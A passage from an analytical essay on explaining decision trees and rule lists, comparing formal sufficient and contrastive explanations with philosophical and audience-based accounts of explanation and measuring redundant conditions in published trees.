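A program that works directly on the model can still give a misleading answer if it computes the wrong quantity. Marques-Silva gives an example with SHAP, the tool that Rudin and colleagues considered unnecessary for sparse trees. His tree predicts a number from three features. Whenever x1 = 1, it predicts 1/2 regardless of the other two, so the only AXp for an input with x1 = 1 is {1}. SHAP computes how far the average prediction moves when one learns a feature's value, averaged over every order in which the features could be learned. For the input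 (1,1,2), the exact scores are 0 for x1, −0.0625 for x2 and −0.25 for x3.

The feature x1 settles the prediction but gets a score of zero because its effects cancel out. Learning x1 first lowers the average from 13/16 to 1/2, while learning it last raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. The scores may be correct as an answer to a question about averages, but anyone who used them to answer the WHY question would name the two features that made no difference. This is a good argument for defining what an explanation is before computing one, even for a tree small enough to read.

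### Whether people can find these answers themselves

The premise about human readers has less support than the rest of the argument. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tested no readers. They measured the unnecessary conditions in a path or rule that someone copies out in full. A reader who tries to shorten it might leave out some of those conditions.

This reader can succeed on a small enough tree. The deletion algorithm needs five checks for the tic-tac-toe tree, each against at most five paths, and a patient person could do that on paper without automated help. The tree is therefore comprehensible, by the definition that proponents of this view use, to anyone who knows the procedure. But the reader has to learn a formal definition and a method for applying it, which is much of what those proponents were asking for.

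The mistake Izza and colleagues made over the four-corner input is some evidence for their own view. They know the definition as well as anyone, the tree has only five features, and they say they reached their sets by careful analysis. This is only one mistake, but ordinary readers of larger trees are unlikely to be more reliable.

### Whether surplus conditions spoil an answer

A path explanation gives a correct rule. It fails Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's standard only because they also require the rule to be irreducible. They acknowledge that their conclusion about decision trees and lists holds "as long as model comprehensibility is premised on succinctness".

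They expect that people would relate far better to "x3 = 1 and x5 = 1" than to a rule with all five features. Izza and colleagues add that unnecessary conditions in a medical explanation may keep a physician from focusing on the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis. The two-condition rule also has a logical advantage, because it covers eight inputs while the five-condition rule covers only the input that prompted the question. A reader may also assume that every condition in an answer matters. Someone who sees "x1 = 0" in the reason for a predicted win could conclude that x benefits from not having the centre.

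These are good reasons to prefer the shorter rule, but they don't show that the longer one fails as an answer. The definition of comprehensibility is also stricter than these reasons justify. In the message tree from the start, each path has at most three tests. Someone who uses all three to explain the tree's result for the short follow-up from a known author has included one unnecessary condition, so by that definition they haven't given the required answer, though few people would call their explanation incomprehensible.

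An irreducible answer, however, can be far too long to follow. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede this, and Marques-Silva describes a remedy that relaxes the guarantee by letting an explanation leave out more features if the prediction then changes with only a small probability. If the aim is to help people understand, it seems odd to accept a small chance of error to shorten a long answer but not to accept an unnecessary condition in a short one.

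Deleting conditions can also lose information. Izza and colleagues discuss a tree that predicts re-arrest from prior offences, age and juvenile crimes. For a 25-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the juvenile record makes no difference, so the AXp contains only the two prior offences and the age of 25. The path includes the unnecessary test for juvenile crimes, but it also gives ranges of two or three prior offences and an age of at most 25, so a 22-year-old can learn more from it than from the AXp.

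That paper's remedy keeps the path's ranges and deletes only the unnecessary features. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) likewise describes "general" sufficient reasons, which are weaker conditions than ordinary ones and give more information about the decision. Both remedies are formal definitions, so they support the view that one is needed, but they also show that the AXp isn't the only candidate.

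Even when the features have only two values, more than one set of them can be sufficient and irreducible. For the four-corner input, {2,4} and {3,5} are equally good by the definition. But the path for this input tests only x1, x2 and x4, and Izza and colleagues say that {3,5} offers little insight into why inputs on that path get a 1. They therefore restrict their answers to features on the path, which leaves {2,4}. The answer then depends on the path, which is one of the internal details that were supposed to be of no interest to the person asking.

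*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that an AXp guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence. In the admissions classifier of Shih and colleagues, for example, one irreducible explanation for an applicant with all four features is work experience, a first application and a passed exam. The estimated probability that the applicant belongs in the "admit" class is 99.7% with good grades as well, but only 56.4% without them, just above the 50% threshold. The explanation leaves grades out because the decision doesn't depend on them, though an applicant would surely want to know how close the decision would have been without them.

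*ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that can answer questions about a partly specified case, such as an applicant whose income is unknown. The standard definition of a sufficient reason doesn't apply there, because the tree's prediction may depend on the missing values. The tool combines overlapping conditions, so "x > 0" and "x > 5" become "x > 5", but its answers can still contain conditions that an AXp would leave out.

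Marques-Silva and Ignatiev could meet most of these objections by adjusting the definition, but adjusting it for a reader who does care about the model's internal details is harder. An engineer who suspects a fault in the tic-tac-toe tree may need to know that it tested x1, x2 and x4 before reaching its prediction, and the explanation {3,5} leaves out all three.

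## The view that an explanation depends on who asks and why

A player who wonders why the tic-tac-toe tree predicts a win may ask "why this prediction?", and so may an engineer who suspects a fault in the tree. The player wants to hear about two corners, and the engineer about which squares the tree tested. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that no single kind of answer can serve both, because the same words can express different questions. Philosophers of science came to this idea after several attempts to define explanation without mentioning the person who asks.

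### Explanation as deduction

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argue that explaining an event means deducing it from particular facts and general laws. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, whose column drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass. The particular facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury and that it was put into hot water. The general laws describe how glass and mercury expand.

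They set four requirements. The event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include a general law that the deduction needs, be testable by observation, and be true.

A rule about a classifier fits this pattern well. The law is that the tic-tac-toe tree predicts 1 for every input with x3 = 1 and x5 = 1. The particular fact is that the input (0,0,1,0,1) has those values, and the prediction follows from the law and this fact. But the full path, with all five literals, meets the four requirements just as well. Only a false rule fails them, such as one taken from a second model that is wrong about the first. Rudin makes a similar complaint about explaining black boxes.

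Hempel and Oppenheim also hold that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know the event happened. This fits decision trees unusually well, because tracing an input down the tree both produces the prediction and deduces it from a rule. If explanation were only deduction, an interpretable model would be its own explanation.

### The hexed salt

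In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) argues that this account is too permissive. One of his counterexamples, which he credits to Henry Kyburg, concerns a sample of table salt that dissolves in water. The proposed explanation is that someone cast a dissolving spell on the salt, and that all table salt under such a spell dissolves in water. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the deduction needs the law about spells. But the spell doesn't explain why the salt dissolved, because table salt dissolves in water without one.

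The path explanation for (0,0,1,0,1) contains three irrelevant conditions. "The tree predicts a win because x lacks the centre and holds both right-hand corners, and it predicts a win for every board like that" is a correct deduction from true premises, but the tree would also have predicted a win if x had held the centre.

Salmon's first, rough repair is to require that the explanatory facts make the event substantially more probable than it was before. If all 32 inputs to the tic-tac-toe tree are equally likely, the chance of a predicted win is 25/32, or 78%. Learning that x lacks the centre lowers it to 9/16, or 56%. But learning the whole path raises it to 100%, so we have to apply the test to each literal separately. Once we know that x holds both right-hand corners, the chance is already 100%, and learning that x lacks the centre doesn't change it.

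Requiring an explanation to be irreducible gets rid of the spell too, since being table salt is enough by itself. But Salmon has another example that irreducibility doesn't handle. John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills, and he doesn't become pregnant. Suppose we write this as a classifier with two features, and suppose for simplicity that the pills always work:

```
IF man OR takes the pill   THEN avoids pregnancy
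ELSE                            may become pregnant
```

For John Jones, "man" is a sufficient set and so is "takes the pill". Neither contains a smaller sufficient set, so both are AXps, and the definition doesn't rank the sensible answer above the other. The 19-year-old man with five prior offences also had two separate sets of conditions that each guaranteed a predicted arrest, but both seemed worth telling him. The pills seem absurd because everybody who hears about John Jones takes it for granted that men don't become pregnant, and a definition based only on the classifier can't take account of that.

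### Contrast classes and relevance relations

In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) treats the assumptions people leave unstated as part of the question. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam was the one who ate it, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a reasonable answer to the third question but doesn't answer the second. Van Fraassen uses the term contrast class for the set containing what actually happened and the alternatives the asker has in mind.

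Two people can have the same alternatives in mind and still want different things. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is impudent if the father wanted to know whether they were expecting company, but it's exactly right if the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit. So a question also needs a relevance relation, which settles what sort of fact counts as a reason. Van Fraassen writes a why-question as

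```
Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩
```

where P is the fact to be explained, X is the contrast class and R is the relevance relation. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A bears the relation R to P and X.

The player and the engineer ask about the same P and X but differ in R. The player counts as reasons the squares whose contents fix the prediction, while the engineer counts the steps in the tree's evaluation, including the useless test of the centre.

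With only two classes, "why 1?" and "why 1 rather than 0?" amount to the same question. This changes with a third class. Consider a lender that uses this list:

```
IF at least 4 bad trades   THEN reject
ELSE IF income is high     THEN approve
ELSE                            refer to a human
```

The list refers an applicant who has no bad trades and a low income. The only AXp contains both features, because it has to rule out rejection and approval together. But an applicant who had hoped for approval is asking "why refer me rather than approve me?", and low income answers that completely, since nobody with a low income gets approved. Somebody at the lender who had expected a rejection needs to hear only that there were no bad trades. One can define this exactly. A set S rules out a particular class q if

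```
∀x ∈ F:  [xi = vi for every i in S]  →  κ(x) ≠ q
```

This condition is weaker than sufficiency, so it allows shorter answers, but someone has to supply q.

Van Fraassen gives formal rules considerable credit. An answer gets his highest marks for favouring P, the fact to be explained, over its alternatives if, with the relevant background theory, it implies P and rules the alternatives out. Every sufficient set does this. He also asks whether a rival answer makes part of the answer irrelevant, a test that counts against the idle literals on a path.

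Van Fraassen's account counts against the idea that a model can be its own explanation. He rejects the view that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation of everything, and that our interests only limit how much of it we can take in. Such a being would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but "that information is, in and by itself, not an explanation", just as nobody is a neighbour except in relation to someone else. On this account, a person with the whole tic-tac-toe tree on paper has all the information about the tree and is well placed to answer questions about it, but doesn't yet have an explanation of anything.

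In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Salmon and Kitcher (1997) raise the well-known objection that unless van Fraassen restricts the relevance relation, anything can count as an explanation. An astrologer could choose a relation that makes the position of Mars relevant to a loan refusal, and "because of Mars" would then be an answer. Salmon and Kitcher argue that if van Fraassen does add restrictions, the traditional problems of explanation return. Van Fraassen does say that context only narrows down the factors that are already scientifically relevant, but this leaves open what makes a factor relevant.

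For classifiers, a formal definition can supply the missing restriction. If someone asks which features mattered, the answer can be limited to features that belong to some AXp, which excludes both Mars and the empty centre square. Context would then determine which of the remaining features to cite. Combining the two views this way seems to me better than treating them as rivals, though the engineer would need a different restriction.

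### What people ask for

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complains that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and draws four lessons for them.

Miller's first lesson is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why P happened instead of some Q they have in mind, even when they don't mention Q. The second is that people expect an explanation to be selective. They rarely want the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes out of a very large number, though cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. The third is that probabilities matter less than causes, so a statistical generalization is an unsatisfying explanation unless a causal explanation comes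 with it. Lastly, explanations are social. One person gives them to another, and fits them to what he or she thinks the other already believes.

Philosophers still dispute whether all explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that they are and thinks that traditional theories could account for them even if they were. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (online 2022) likewise argues that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question should be equivalent. Neither objection undermines the practical advice to find out which alternative someone has in mind.

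Contrastive answers can also be easier to give, a point that Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, take from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The explainer needs to understand only the difference between two cases and can leave out every cause they share. Suppose someone asks why the tic-tac-toe tree predicts a win for the board where x holds all four corners, (0,1,1,1,1), but not for (0,0,1,0,0). Each AXp for the first board contains two corners. But x holds the bottom-right corner on both boards, so it is enough to say that x also holds the bottom-left on the first. Adding that corner to the second board would change its prediction to a win.

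For decision trees, one can even read the answers to a WHYNOT question off the model, provided one looks at the right paths. Izza and colleagues show that every contrastive explanation corresponds to a path in the tree. The reader takes each path that ends in the other class and notes where the input departs from it. For (0,0,1,0,1), three paths lead to 0:

| Path to a prediction of 0 | Features on which the input differs |
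|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | x2, x5 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | x3 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | x5 |

The set in the first row isn't irreducible, because it contains the one in the last row. Removing it leaves {3} and {5}, the two CXps. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that computing all the contrastive explanations of a tree's prediction is feasible, while listing all the prediction's sufficient reasons is typically infeasible.

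AXps do less well on selection. They leave out features that are logically unnecessary for the prediction, but they don't account for what the listener finds surprising. If a player already knows that x holds the bottom-right corner and asks why the tree predicts a win, a friend would mention only the top-right corner, while the AXp includes both. For a tree with long paths, an AXp may contain a dozen conditions, and Miller's survey suggests that people would want only one or two.

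### Definitions that include an audience

Two recent papers include the audience in their definition of explanation. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. Under their definition, a model is explainable if it has a representation that is accurate, uses a language the audience can understand, and fulfills the purpose.

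They then offer a test for whether a model is "inherently explainable". They present it as a sufficient condition only, so a model that fails may still be explainable. To apply the test, one draws the model as a graph of operations and divides it into parts. Each part needs a hypothesis, which is a claim in plain terms about what the part does, and evidence that the claim is true. One also has to explain how the parts combine, since knowing what a model does with age and what it does with blood pressure doesn't tell us whether it adds the two effects or multiplies them. The model passes if valid explanations cover every part and every combination, up to the model as a whole.

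Their worked example is PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. The explanation has one hypothesis for each of the model's 12 predictors, such as that each additional year of age raises the risk by 7–8%. Four more hypotheses explain how predictors combine within groups such as demographics, and a final one covers the whole model. They intended the explanation for academics who work with predictive models. They accept that a patient would need a different one, and that their framework doesn't establish whether an explanation is good for the person who receives it.

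A regression with 10,000 features will probably fail the test unless the features fall into meaningful groups. Each coefficient is easy to explain. It is also true that the model adds up all 10,000 contributions, but Merry and colleagues call that statement explanatorily vacuous because it helps nobody see why the model predicts what it does.

They are more lenient with decision trees. They treat each path as a separate hypothesis and explain how the paths combine by saying that exactly one matches any input. This is true of a tree with eight leaves or 1,024, but for the larger tree it seems as uninformative as "all 10,000 features add up". The test also accepts paths with unnecessary conditions, since such a path is still an accurate claim. For the tic-tac-toe tree, one could instead offer the hypothesis "the centre, or two corners on the same side", with a check of all 32 inputs as evidence.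 The framework allows both explanations and doesn't rank them.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by what the user can do. Let m be the model, let h be the user's own way of reaching a conclusion, and let τ translate between the model's variables and the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

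```
τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))
```

They call this inference equivariance. It means that running the model and translating its output gives the user the same result as translating the input and working out the answer unaided. In their example, the inputs are pictures of the digits 0 and 1. The model's first feature records whether the digit is a one, and its second records whether it is red. For a black zero, the features are (0,0) and the model outputs 1, which translates to "even". A person given the translated features, "not a one, not red", also concludes that the digit is even.

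In principle, any function is interpretable to somebody. A user who believes that the tic-tac-toe tree predicts a win for the centre or two corners on the same side will agree with it on all 32 inputs, so the tree is fully interpretable to that user. A user who thinks that only the centre matters will agree with it on 23. Barbiero and colleagues would call the tree partly interpretable to that user, since they treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

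Checking the definition directly is infeasible for large inputs, because even a picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible values. Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for a small set of concepts that contains all the information relevant to the prediction, and check agreement on those concepts.

Interpretability can depend on the user without being a matter of taste. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, also treats it as a matter of degree, which depends on how well someone grasps the whole function that a model computes. But he wants this grasp to be more than a feeling of understanding. People should be able to teach it, acquire it and check it in one another, for instance by asking how a change to the input would alter the output.

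Inference equivariance tests only whether the user's conclusions match the model's, so a user could pass by memorizing a table of 32 answers. That user could predict everything the tree does and still have no ready answer to "why this prediction?", although they could work one out from the table.

### A traceable tree that tells a reader little

A decision tree that classifies points by which side of the line y = x they fall on is a problem for all of these accounts. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath), which gives this example, says that the tree's if-then rules are as informative to a human as the weights in a neural network.

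Suppose a decision tree must classify points (x, y), where x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 100, as class 1 if y is greater than x and class 0 otherwise. Each test in the tree compares one coordinate with a fixed number, so each leaf covers a rectangle of points. The points (1,1), (2,2) and so on up to (100,100) all have class 0. No two of them can share a leaf, since a rectangle that contains (3,3) and (7,7), for example, also contains (3,7), which has class 1. These points therefore need 100 leaves. By the same reasoning, the points just above them, (1,2) to (99,100), which all have class 1, need another 99. The tree therefore needs at least 199 leaves to express "y is greater than x".

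A path in this tree might have the conditions that x is at most 41 and y is more than 41. These conditions are true and sufficient, and neither is redundant. For the point (30,70), the only AXp is that x = 30 and y = 70 guarantee the prediction. Like the path, it leaves out the comparison of x with y. As with the re-arrest tree, the path is more helpful because it gives ranges.

The audience-relative definitions don't settle the matter by themselves. Under inference equivariance, the tree is perfectly interpretable to anyone who already compares y with x, because that person will agree with it on every input, even though its paths would have taught them nothing. The test in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* accepts 199 true statements about paths. It also accepts the single hypothesis that the tree predicts whether y is greater than x, but somebody has to think of that hypothesis first. The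 tree lacks y − x as a feature. If it had that feature, two leaves would be enough, and the path and the AXp would both give the reason that a person wants.

### Experiments with readers

Izza and colleagues write that succinct explanations are "generally accepted to be easier to understand by human decision makers". This is plausible, but it is the kind of statement Miller means when he says that researchers trust their own intuitions. He adds that the experts who best understand a model are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

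A direct test would show one group the full path for a prediction and another group an irreducible sufficient set for the same prediction, then compare what they learned. For (0,0,1,0,1), one could ask both groups what the tree would predict if x also held the centre. Only the sufficient set gives enough information to answer, and some readers of the full path may guess wrongly. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, so nobody can yet quantify how much the sufficient set helps.

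The nearest evidence comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), which tested which properties of an explanation make people slower to use it. Its results mainly concern response time, not accuracy, though the paper predicts that people under time pressure would make mistakes where these participants only slowed down. It leaves open whether people would prefer the same properties if they weren't being timed. It also notes that if some kinds of complexity burden people little, designers could use them to make explanations more faithful to the model. For the same reason, it matters how much an idle literal slows a reader. If the delay is a second or two, a path with one idle literal is hardly a failure.

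*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) acknowledges that irreducible explanations can also be too long. It judges their length by George Miller's limit on how many items people can hold in short-term memory. Readers may still not understand an explanation with few enough conditions to meet that limit, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

### Correctness first, presentation afterwards

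People who want formal definitions can accept nearly all of this and still insist that a program first compute correct answers, and that someone then choose one and word it for the audience. Both the player, who hears about two corners, and the lender's auditor, who gets the complete list of AXps, receive correct answers.

Some writers who stress the audience also distinguish between parts of an explanation. Merry, Riddle and Warren separate the hypothesis from the evidence, so that a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist checks the trials behind the claim. Sheh and Monteath separate the source of an explanation from its presentation, and complain that most definitions cover only the presentation.

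An explanation can satisfy its audience and still be false. Sheh and Monteath consider a service robot whose owner asks about its surprising behaviour. They think it may be better to give an explanation the owner is likely to accept than a true one, as long as it matches what the robot does in the situations where people will see the robot. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they require the real reason. If a bank used the first standard for loan refusals, it could give every applicant a plausible but false reason, and the applicants would have no way to tell that it was false.

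Correctness therefore has to be considered from the start, and so does some of what the audience contributes. Rewording can't turn "x = 30 and y = 70" into "y is greater than x" unless someone decides that the explanation may use comparisons between features. For the applicant whom the lender refers to a human, a program that starts from the standard definition returns two features. It can return low income alone, with a proof that this rules out approval, only after someone specifies that the applicant was hoping for approval.

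## How far readings of trees and rule lists differ from formal answers

In the tic-tac-toe tree, one path has five literals, but two of them are enough to determine the prediction. Izza and colleagues prove that this gap can be as large as the number of features allows, even in the smallest tree that represents a function.

### Trees that compute "or"

Consider a function of m yes-or-no features that is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

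```
f(x1, …, xm) = x1 or x2 or … or xm
```

Any decision tree that computes f correctly predicts 0 when every feature is 0, and the path to that prediction must test every feature. If the path skipped one, changing that feature to 1 would leave the input on the same path, so the tree would still predict 0 although f would now be 1.

If only the last feature tested on that path is changed to 1, the input follows the same path until the last test, where it branches to a leaf that predicts 1. Its path has m literals, and in m − 1 of them a feature equals 0. The one feature that equals 1 guarantees the prediction by itself, so the other m − 1 literals are redundant. With 20 features, they make up 95% of the path.

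The order of the tests plays no part in this argument, so nobody can avoid the long path by training a better tree.

How much this matters depends on which inputs occur. If all inputs are equally likely, half have a 1 in the first feature tested and leave the tree there, a quarter leave at the second test, and so on. A path that ends at test k has redundancy (k − 1)/k. For large m, the average redundancy over all inputs is 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, and an input goes through two tests on average. By contrast, in a tree that checks patients for 20 rare warning signs, the average redundancy for flagged patients is 82% if each has exactly one sign and all the signs are equally common.

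### Which trees have no redundancy

By definition, a tree is free of redundancy if and only if every path is a prime implicant of its class, meaning that no literal on the path can be dropped. Because the paths of a tree never overlap, only functions that can be described by non-overlapping prime implicants can have such a tree.

The "or" function can't be described by prime implicants that don't overlap. Its prime implicants for class 1 are x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and so on, and an input with two 1s satisfies two of them. A tree has to send that input down a single path, so it adds x1 = 0 to the path for x2 = 1. The added literal stops the paths from overlapping but isn't needed for the prediction.

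By contrast, the function "if x1 = 1, predict x2, otherwise predict x3" has a tree with four paths of two literals each, and every literal is necessary. Even this tree doesn't show every reason for a prediction. For the input (1,1,1), the path gives x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, but x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 also guarantee the prediction.

Even very small trees can have redundant paths, which include a condition the prediction doesn't need. Any two-class tree with three leaves and two yes-or-no features has one. Suppose such a tree predicts 1 if A holds and otherwise tests B. The second test is pointless unless its two leaves predict different classes, so one of them also predicts 1. If that is the leaf where B holds, its path is "not A, and B", but B alone is enough because the tree also predicts 1 whenever A holds. The same reasoning applies if it is the other leaf, with "not B" in place of B.

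Izza and colleagues conclude that a tree without redundancy is extremely unlikely in practice. They proved which trees have no redundancy, but they didn't count how many functions can be represented by such a tree, and their own experiments include a few exceptions.

### Published trees

They checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, some from the early days of tree learning. All 24 have at least one redundant path. The share of redundant paths ranges from 11% to 80%, with a median of a third. Eight of the trees have only three leaves, and each of those has one redundant path. In the message tree, which is one of the 24, two of the four paths contain one unnecessary literal out of three, and a quarter of all possible messages follow one of those two paths. These are teaching examples, which authors keep small and simple, so they are weak evidence of how much redundancy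 a working model has.

Trees from algorithms that penalize every extra leaf are a harder test of the idea that a good enough tree explains itself. Izza and colleagues found unnecessary literals on 55% to 75% of the paths in four published trees, which came from the algorithm behind the tic-tac-toe tree and from its successor. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a penalty on leaves doesn't penalize such literals.

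Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, goes through the tic-tac-toe tree path by path. The table adds the number of inputs that follow each path:

| Path | Prediction | Features needed | Redundancy | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 | x1 | 0% | 16 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | x2, x4 | 33% | 4 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 1 | 1 | x2, x5 | 50% | 2 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | 0 | x1, x4, x5 | 25% | 2 |
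| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | x1, x2, x3 | 0% | 4 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | x3, x4 | 50% | 2 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 1 | 1 | x3, x5 | 60% | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | 0 | x1, x4, x5 | 40% | 1 |

(For the third and fourth rows he prints 60% and 40%, but his own feature sets give 50% and 25%.)

How redundant this tree appears depends on the measure. Six of its eight paths are redundant, and the worst is 60% redundant. But only 12 of the 32 inputs follow a redundant path, and the average redundancy over all 32 is 15%. Half of the inputs go straight to the leaf for x1 = 1, and the path to that leaf has no redundant conditions.

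A similar problem appears in the Monk 2 benchmark, which Rudin used to show that an optimized tree can be both smaller and more accurate than one from CART. Ten of the 16 paths in the CART tree are redundant, compared with five of the nine in the optimized tree, but the redundant paths cover 22% of feature space in the CART tree and 48% in the optimized one. A reader of the optimized tree therefore has less to read overall but, if all inputs are equally likely, is more likely to get a path with unnecessary conditions.

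### Trees trained on public data

Izza and colleagues also trained trees on 67 public datasets. They used Interpretable AI (IAI), a recent tool designed to produce interpretable trees, and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), an older one. They limited the IAI trees to six levels, partly because deeper trees usually had a higher share of redundant paths.

On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees were redundant, and these paths covered 20.1% of feature space. For ITI the averages were 46.9% and 37.7%. The datasets differed enormously, as these results for IAI show:

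| Dataset | Paths | Redundant paths | Feature space they cover | Average redundancy on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car (rating cars) | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 20 | 80% | 44% | 24% |
| adult (income from census data) | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| letter (26 printed letters) | 64 | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| pendigits (ten handwritten digits) | 61 | 0% | 0% | none |

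Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of a random input's path that someone could delete. This share is about 40% for the car data and about 6% for the census data.

The tree for handwritten digits is nontrivial and has no redundancy, so it is one of the exceptions to the claim that such trees are extremely unlikely. Having many classes is probably part of the reason. A test is redundant only if inputs that fail it but match the rest of the path still get the same class, which should happen less often with ten or 26 classes than with two.

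Paths in deep trees can contain far more tests that could be removed. On a thyroid dataset, ITI grew a tree with 48 levels and a path of length 40, but an irreducible answer drawn from that path needs only five or six features. ITI often tests the same feature several times on a path, so some of the 40 tests may be repeats that a reader could merge without any theory of explanation.

Another ITI tree has a path of length 10 that contains 39 irreducible answers, each with two to four features. Which literals count as redundant therefore depends on which answer one keeps.

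### Answers restricted to the path

All of these measurements delete literals from a path and never add a feature from elsewhere in the tree. An AXp is path-restricted if it uses only features tested on the input's path. The four-corner input (0,1,1,1,1) has four AXps, and only {2,4} is path-restricted.

Every input has at least one path-restricted AXp. The features on the path are sufficient, so the deletion algorithm can start from them instead of from all the features.

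Izza and colleagues then replace the input's exact values with the values that the path allows. Let S be a set of features on the path, and let Vi be the set of values that the path allows for feature i. S is sufficient for the whole path if

```
∀x ∈ F:  [xi ∈ Vi for every i in S]  →  κ(x) = c
```

If S is also irreducible, they call it an abductive path explanation. It holds for every input that reaches the leaf, so a program could compute one for each leaf and print it there. The tic-tac-toe tree would need only eight explanations. People who like to read their models would keep the tree and also see which tests mattered. For a single input, an even shorter explanation may exist, because an exact value can guarantee more than a range.

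Restricting answers to the features tested on a path can exclude other AXps. In the message tree, a single test of length leads to the prediction "skips" for a long follow-up from an unknown author, so the path-restricted answer is that the message is long. But the tree predicts "skips" for any follow-up from an unknown author, whatever its length, so {thread, author} is also an AXp. Izza and colleagues regard only the first answer as interesting for that path. The sender might disagree, because someone told only that the message was too long may shorten it and find that the tree still predicts "skips".

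Restricting explanations to a path causes more problems for contrastive answers. On the path x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 1, the contrastive path explanations are {2} and {4}. The first means that losing the top-left corner would change the prediction for some input on this path, but not necessarily for every input. If x holds all four corners, losing only the top-left one doesn't change the prediction, because the CXps for that board are {2,3} and {4,5}. A path-restricted answer to a WHYNOT question can therefore include a change that wouldn't alter the prediction.

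Measuring redundancy within the path also misses some shorter answers. For example, when Rudin's three-rule list predicts an arrest for the 19-year-old man, the rule that applies has zero redundancy, but his five prior offences alone would have been enough for that prediction.

### How a reading of a rule list goes wrong

Unlike a path, the rule that applied in a list may not guarantee the prediction by itself, as the six-feature list showed. A smaller list, with the input (0,1,1), makes the reason easier to see:

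```
IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1   THEN 1
ELSE IF x3 = 1         THEN 0
ELSE                        1
```

The second rule applies and predicts 0, but x3 = 1 isn't enough for that prediction, because the first rule predicts 1 for the input (1,1,1). The correct answer is x1 = 0 and x3 = 1.

A path in a tree includes the outcome of every test along the way. A rule list is less explicit, because "ELSE" stands for the failure of all the earlier rules, and a rule with several conditions can fail in several ways. The reader has to work out which failed conditions to cite.

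Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a procedure that a person could follow by hand:

1. Take all the features in the rule that applied.
2. Go through the earlier rules that predict a different class. For each one, add the feature in the first condition that the input fails.

The resulting set is always sufficient. If its features keep their values, the rule that gave the prediction still matches, and any earlier rule that applies instead must predict the same class. For the small list above, step 1 gives x3 and step 2 adds x1, so the result is the correct set, {x1, x3}.

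The procedure can still include unnecessary facts. Suppose Rudin's list classifies a 19-year-old woman with one prior offence. No rule applies, so the default predicts no arrest, and step 1 adds nothing. The first rule, for men aged 18 to 20, fails on sex. The second, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, fails first on age. The third, for people with more than three prior offences, fails on prior offences. The answer is therefore that she is a woman, is 19 and has one prior offence. Her age isn't needed, because a woman of any age with one prior offence gets the same prediction. The procedure includes it only because age comes before offences in the second rule.

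The procedure also takes no account of later rules, which can make a condition redundant. One example from Marques-Silva and Ignatiev has seven features:

```
IF x1 = 1 AND x3 = 1        THEN 0
ELSE IF x1 = 1 AND x5 = 1   THEN 0
ELSE IF x2 = 1 AND x4 = 1   THEN 1
ELSE IF x1 = 1 AND x7 = 1   THEN 0
ELSE IF x4 = 0 AND x6 = 1   THEN 1
ELSE IF x4 = 0 AND x6 = 0   THEN 1
ELSE IF x2 = 0 AND x6 = 1   THEN 1
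ELSE                             0
```

(They print "or" instead of "and" in the fifth, sixth and seventh rules. With "or", x1 = 0 would be enough by itself, which contradicts their own analysis.)

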